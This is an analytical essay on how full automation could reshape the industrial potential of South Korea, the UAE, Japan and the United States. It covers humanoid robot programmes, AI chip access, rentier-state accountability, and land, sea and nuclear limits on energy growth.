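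With full automation, South Korea could fix its labor shortage through a modest industrial project, something no government has managed to do with payments to parents. The country expects to lose 12 million people of working age by 2050. At Binder's rate of four workers per robot, three million robots could do their work. At $30,000 each, the robots would cost $90 billion, about 5% of one year's GDP. If each used a kilowatt, together they would need three gigawatts, the output of two or three nuclear reactors.

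South Korea is trying to build such robots. In April 2025 the government brought together about 40 companies and universities in the K-Humanoid Alliance. The alliance aims to have a commercial humanoid by 2028 that weighs less than 60 kilograms and can lift at least 20. Samsung has taken control of Rainbow Robotics, which grew out of the team that built the country's first walking humanoid. According to EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026), the country is targeting 20 trillion won (about $14 billion) of investment in manufacturing AI. Researchers at Stanford counted five notable South Korean AI models in 2025, well behind the American and Chinese totals.

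The most advanced programme belongs to Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics. In January 2026 Hyundai announced plans for an American factory that could make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. Its humanoid robot, Atlas, would start work at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia. The union at Hyundai's South Korean plants responded that no robot would enter them without its agreement. A country may therefore face a severe shortage of future workers while its present workers resist automation and its leading company builds the robots abroad.

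None of the programmes has yet produced humanoids in large numbers, and the six leading makers are all Chinese. But South Korea has most of what a robot industry needs. It makes memory chips, batteries, motors, steel and machine tools. Of the three countries, it probably has the most to gain from combining them.

### The Emirates' AI build-out

The Emirates' government funds manage roughly $2 trillion, enough to buy more than 60 million humanoids at $30,000 each. That is many times what the world's factories could make in a year by 2030, even on an optimistic estimate. The funds hold mostly foreign shares, bonds and property, which give the Emirates a claim on other countries' output. That claim would be worth less if those countries kept their machines for themselves.

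Aluminium is the Emirates' one large domestic heavy industry. Smelters there make about 2.7 million tonnes a year, using an average of roughly 4.6 gigawatts of electricity. They import their bauxite, and in 2025 Guinea revoked the licence of an Emirati company that had been mining it there. The Emirates had the money to buy the mine but no means of making Guinea honour the agreement.

The government now wants to use its energy for computing. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, it announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. At full size, the campus would use slightly more electricity than the aluminium smelters, or about a quarter as much as the whole country uses now. The state-linked AI company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first 200 megawatts are planned for 2026.

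Almost all the Emirates' computing power depends on American permission. To win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, G42 had to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. A preliminary agreement in 2025 reportedly allowed the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies' data centres. When the US Commerce Department approved G42's own purchases that November, it capped them at the equivalent of 35,000 of the newest chips.

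This arrangement gives the Emirates good access to AI but very little control over it. American companies will run most of the machines, and the US government could stop the supply of new ones. The Emirates train their own models, such as the Falcon series, on chips already in the country, and could continue if the supply stopped. They can also bargain, because American AI companies are short of electricity and the Emirates can provide it quickly. Japan and South Korea are in a stronger position because American chip designers could not easily do without Japanese materials and South Korean memory.

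In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments spread data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent extreme concentrations of power. They also want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the best AI. Japan and South Korea would benefit from such a policy. The United Arab Emirates is not a democracy, so a strict version could exclude it.

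### Governments that do not need their people

The Emirates also illustrate Binder's argument about what keeps governments accountable. He reasons that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this has helped keep them accountable. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, he writes, and often do. He adds that "full automation could make every state a petrostate," because citizens would lose their leverage if machines did the work and the fighting, as horses lost their place on farms and in armies when engines arrived.

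The Emirates come close to the arrangement he describes, with foreign workers in place of robots. Residents pay no tax on their wages. Citizens elect only half of the 40 members of a mainly advisory national council. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have almost no prospect of citizenship. If each robot did the work of four people, two million robots could replace nearly all the foreign workers for $60 billion, about 3% of the government's funds. The Emirates have sent hired foreign soldiers to fight in Yemen, although they have also conscripted male citizens since 2014.

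Emirati rulers do, however, provide their citizens with jobs, housing, healthcare and land. Citizens receive a share of the oil wealth without having much power over it, and there are few enough of them for this to be cheap. This may be the most hopeful version of Binder's petrostate, since a robot economy could pay for the same benefits for everyone, although people would still depend on their rulers choosing to be generous.

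Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and high spending weaken demands for accountability, and that oil also pays for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that rising oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

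Japan and South Korea would resemble Norway in this respect, because they would enter automation with working elections and courts. But Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to run the country. Full automation would reduce that need more than oil has anywhere.

Events in South Korea in December 2024 showed why it matters that governments need people. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Crowds gathered, lawmakers climbed fences to vote the decree down, and many soldiers were slow or reluctant to carry out their orders. The attempt collapsed in about six hours. Robot soldiers would have carried out their orders readily unless someone had designed them to refuse illegal ones.

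A government that did not need its people could reinvest more of what its industry made, which would help it gain power relative to other states. Oil states have not become great powers this way, partly because they still depend on other countries for machines and protection. In 1990 Iraq occupied Kuwait, one of the world's richest countries per head, in about two days, and Kuwait regained its independence only because a US-led coalition freed it. Unlike an oilfield, a robot industry could make weapons, though perhaps only while foreign suppliers provided the chips and AI.

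### How much energy the land could supply

If labour stopped limiting a country's industry, energy would eventually limit it, and energy from sunlight takes land. A rough ceiling comes from imagining solar panels over the whole country:

multiple of present energy use = (A × S × 0.20) / E

Here A is the land area, S is the average usable sunlight per square metre, 0.20 is the efficiency of a good panel, and E is current energy use. The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the multiple.

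The World Bank's *Global Photovoltaic Power Potential by Country* (2020) measures how many kilowatt-hours a kilowatt of panels produces in an average day, after losses from heat, dust and shade. Japan averages less than 3.5 kilowatt-hours, the United States between 3.5 and 4.5, and most Middle Eastern countries more than 4.5. The table uses 3.5 for Japan, 4 for South Korea and the United States, and 5 for the Emirates. A value of 3.5 corresponds to 146 watts of usable sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night.

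| | Usable sunlight (W/m²) | Solar ceiling (TW) | Present use (TW) | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 146 | 10.6 | 0.55 | 19 | 4.3 |
| South Korea | 167 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8 | 3.0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 208 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 18 | 4.2 |
| United States | 167 | 305 | 3.0 | 102 | 6.7 |

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* gives a worldwide ceiling of 6,000 terawatts if solar panels covered all land, which is 8.4 doublings from the roughly 18 terawatts in use today. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the possible increase from solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times, or 11.5 doublings, which would require covering much of the oceans as well and using far better panels.

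Sunlight makes little difference to the ranking. According to the World Bank (2020), the best countries, such as Namibia, have slightly less than twice the solar potential of the worst, such as Ireland, so even the largest gap is worth less than one doubling. The ranking depends mainly on how much land a country has relative to the energy it already uses. The Emirates have far more sun than Japan but already use more energy per square kilometre, so they have no more doublings left than Japan does.

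Countries with large territories would therefore regain much of their advantage. The United States now uses 5.5 times as much energy as Japan, but its energy ceiling is 29 times as high. The ratio between the United States and South Korea would rise from 7.5 to over 90. Solar panels covering all of South Korea would supply only about as much energy as the United States uses today.

Growth would reach this limit quickly. In Binder's model of the transition, energy output reaches eight times today's level within five to eight years of full automation. South Korea would then have used up its three doublings. Japan could in principle overtake today's American economy using only its own sunlight, but if American industry also grew, it would pass Japan's ceiling after fewer than two doublings.

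The practical limits are tighter. Forested mountains cover about two-thirds of both Japan and South Korea, and people live and farm on most of the rest. Each halving of the area available for panels leaves room for one fewer doubling. If each country used a tenth of its land, Japan would have room for one doubling and the United States for 3.3, while South Korea could not meet its present needs. The Emirates, which are mostly desert, could cover half their land and have room for 3.2. Turner (2016) estimated that India would need 4% of its land to meet all its energy needs from the sun, and Bangladesh over 10%. South Korea would need 12%, more than the estimate for Bangladesh, because its industry uses so much energy.

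Better technology would raise all the ceilings. In laboratories, panels with several light-absorbing layers have reached nearly twice the efficiency assumed here, which would add almost one doubling. Electric motors and heat pumps need perhaps a third as much energy as the engines and boilers they replace, which could add as many as one and a half more doublings. But every country could use these improvements, so the ratios between them would stay about the same.

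The largest gains would go to countries with a lot of land and few people. Australia receives about as much usable sunlight as the United States but uses a sixteenth of the energy, so it has room to double its energy use more than ten times. China has about as much land as the United States but uses almost twice as much energy, so it has room for fewer than six doublings. Australia has only 27 million people, which supports Binder's claim that a small population would no longer prevent a state from building an enormous industry, though states with little land would have much less room to grow.

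### Imported energy

Japan, South Korea and the Emirates need not rely only on domestic solar power, and Japan and South Korea have never tried to be self-sufficient in energy. But importing fuel works less well as an industry grows. Japan bought about 66 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas in 2024, or 16% of world trade. If its imports quadrupled, they would equal almost two-thirds of that year's world trade, while demand for gas from other automated industries would also be rising.

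Imported electricity could last longer. In Binder's lightweight solar design, extending the power line from 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres lengthens the energy payback time from about 10 days to 28, which is still a small delay for an economy that doubles every year. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the Japanese businessman Masayoshi Son proposed a grid to bring wind and solar power from Mongolia's Gobi desert to South Korea and Japan, but nobody has built it. The obvious route crosses China, which could then cut off power to its neighbours' factories. Energy from Australia would avoid that problem, but ships would have to carry it as hydrogen or ammonia, which wastes much of it.

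### Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors would have suited the Japan of 1941 because they take up little land and need little fuel. A one-gigawatt reactor uses about 25 tonnes of fuel a year, while a coal plant of the same size burns about three million tonnes. A country could store enough nuclear fuel in a few buildings to outlast a long blockade.

The main drawback of nuclear power is that plants take years to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* considers it a poor candidate for rapid growth for this reason and because each plant is large. The Emirates' four reactors at Barakah, which a South Korean company built, supply about a quarter of the country's electricity, and each took around eight years. If spending is spread evenly over those years, the average lag between spending and output is about four years. With that lag on every investment in an economy, a growth rate of 0.5 a year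 would fall to about 0.2. The actual slowdown would be smaller because only the power plants would take this long, and robots working day and night might build them much faster. Solar panels would still have the advantage at first.

Fuel and heat would later become constraints on nuclear power. Matching Japan's solar ceiling would take more than 10,000 large reactors, which would use about two million tonnes of uranium a year. Known resources worldwide are roughly eight million tonnes. Reactors that breed their own fuel could make uranium last at least fifty times longer, though few exist. Seawater also contains vastly more uranium than known deposits on land. The reactors would release more than half as much heat as Japan's land receives from the sun. The sea could carry much of that heat away, but nuclear power would probably only double or quadruple what the country could otherwise reach.

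### Recycling

Recycling could help a country that has no ore, as long as its industry is not growing too fast. Scrap becomes available only when machines wear out, and by then a growing economy needs far more metal than it did when it built them. If machines last T years and the economy doubles every D years, the share of new material that can come from scrap is

r × 2^(−T/D)

where r is the share that recyclers recover. With yearly doubling, 90% recovery and machines that last ten years, scrap would supply less than a tenth of one percent. If machines lasted only one year, like the panels in Binder's solar design, it would supply 45%. At today's growth rates, recycling can supply a large part of an industry's metal. In an industrial explosion it would supply almost none until growth slowed, when a country that had already imported its metal could live largely on its own scrap.

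Japan does have one mineral that this kind of industry would need, iodine, which is in the light-absorbing layer of Binder's panels. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calculates that a system of 18 terawatts would take 1.6 million tonnes of it, a quarter of the world's reserves. Most of those reserves, nearly 5 million tonnes, are in brine beneath Japan. If Japan reached its solar ceiling, it would use about a million tonnes and could sell the rest. It would also need some 9 million tonnes of copper, about ten years of its present use, and would have to buy nearly all of it abroad.

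### Building at sea

Putting solar panels at sea could change the ranking of these countries more than any other option. Under international law, a coastal state has the exclusive right to produce energy up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from its shore. Japan's many remote islands give it about 4.5 million square kilometres of sea, twelve times its land area. The next table assumes that panels at sea would receive as much sun as those on land.

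| | Doublings on land | Doublings on land and sea |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| South Korea | 3.0 | about 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| United States | 6.7 | 7.8 |

If the sea is included, the American ceiling is about five times Japan's, slightly less than the present ratio of their energy use. Lack of space would therefore not cause Japan to fall further behind the United States. South Korea and the Emirates would gain much less from including the sea, because only narrow seas separate them from their neighbours.

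Most floating solar panels today are on reservoirs and other calm water, and nobody has shown that they could survive typhoons in the open Pacific. Panels there would also shade an enormous area of sea and damage marine life. The seabed might supply some of the missing metals. Near the island of Minamitorishima, Japan has been testing equipment to raise mud rich in rare earths from a depth of nearly six kilometres. These rare earths could reduce its dependence on China for magnets.

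Industry at sea would be hard to defend, and other states would have reason to contest it. Japan claims about 400,000 square kilometres of sea around Okinotorishima, a Pacific reef with only two small rocks above water at high tide. China and South Korea say that rocks do not justify a claim of that size. So far the dispute has mostly concerned fishing, surveys and the movements of warships. But if Japan's industry ran on floating solar panels, the waters around the two rocks could supply more energy than all of Japan's land.
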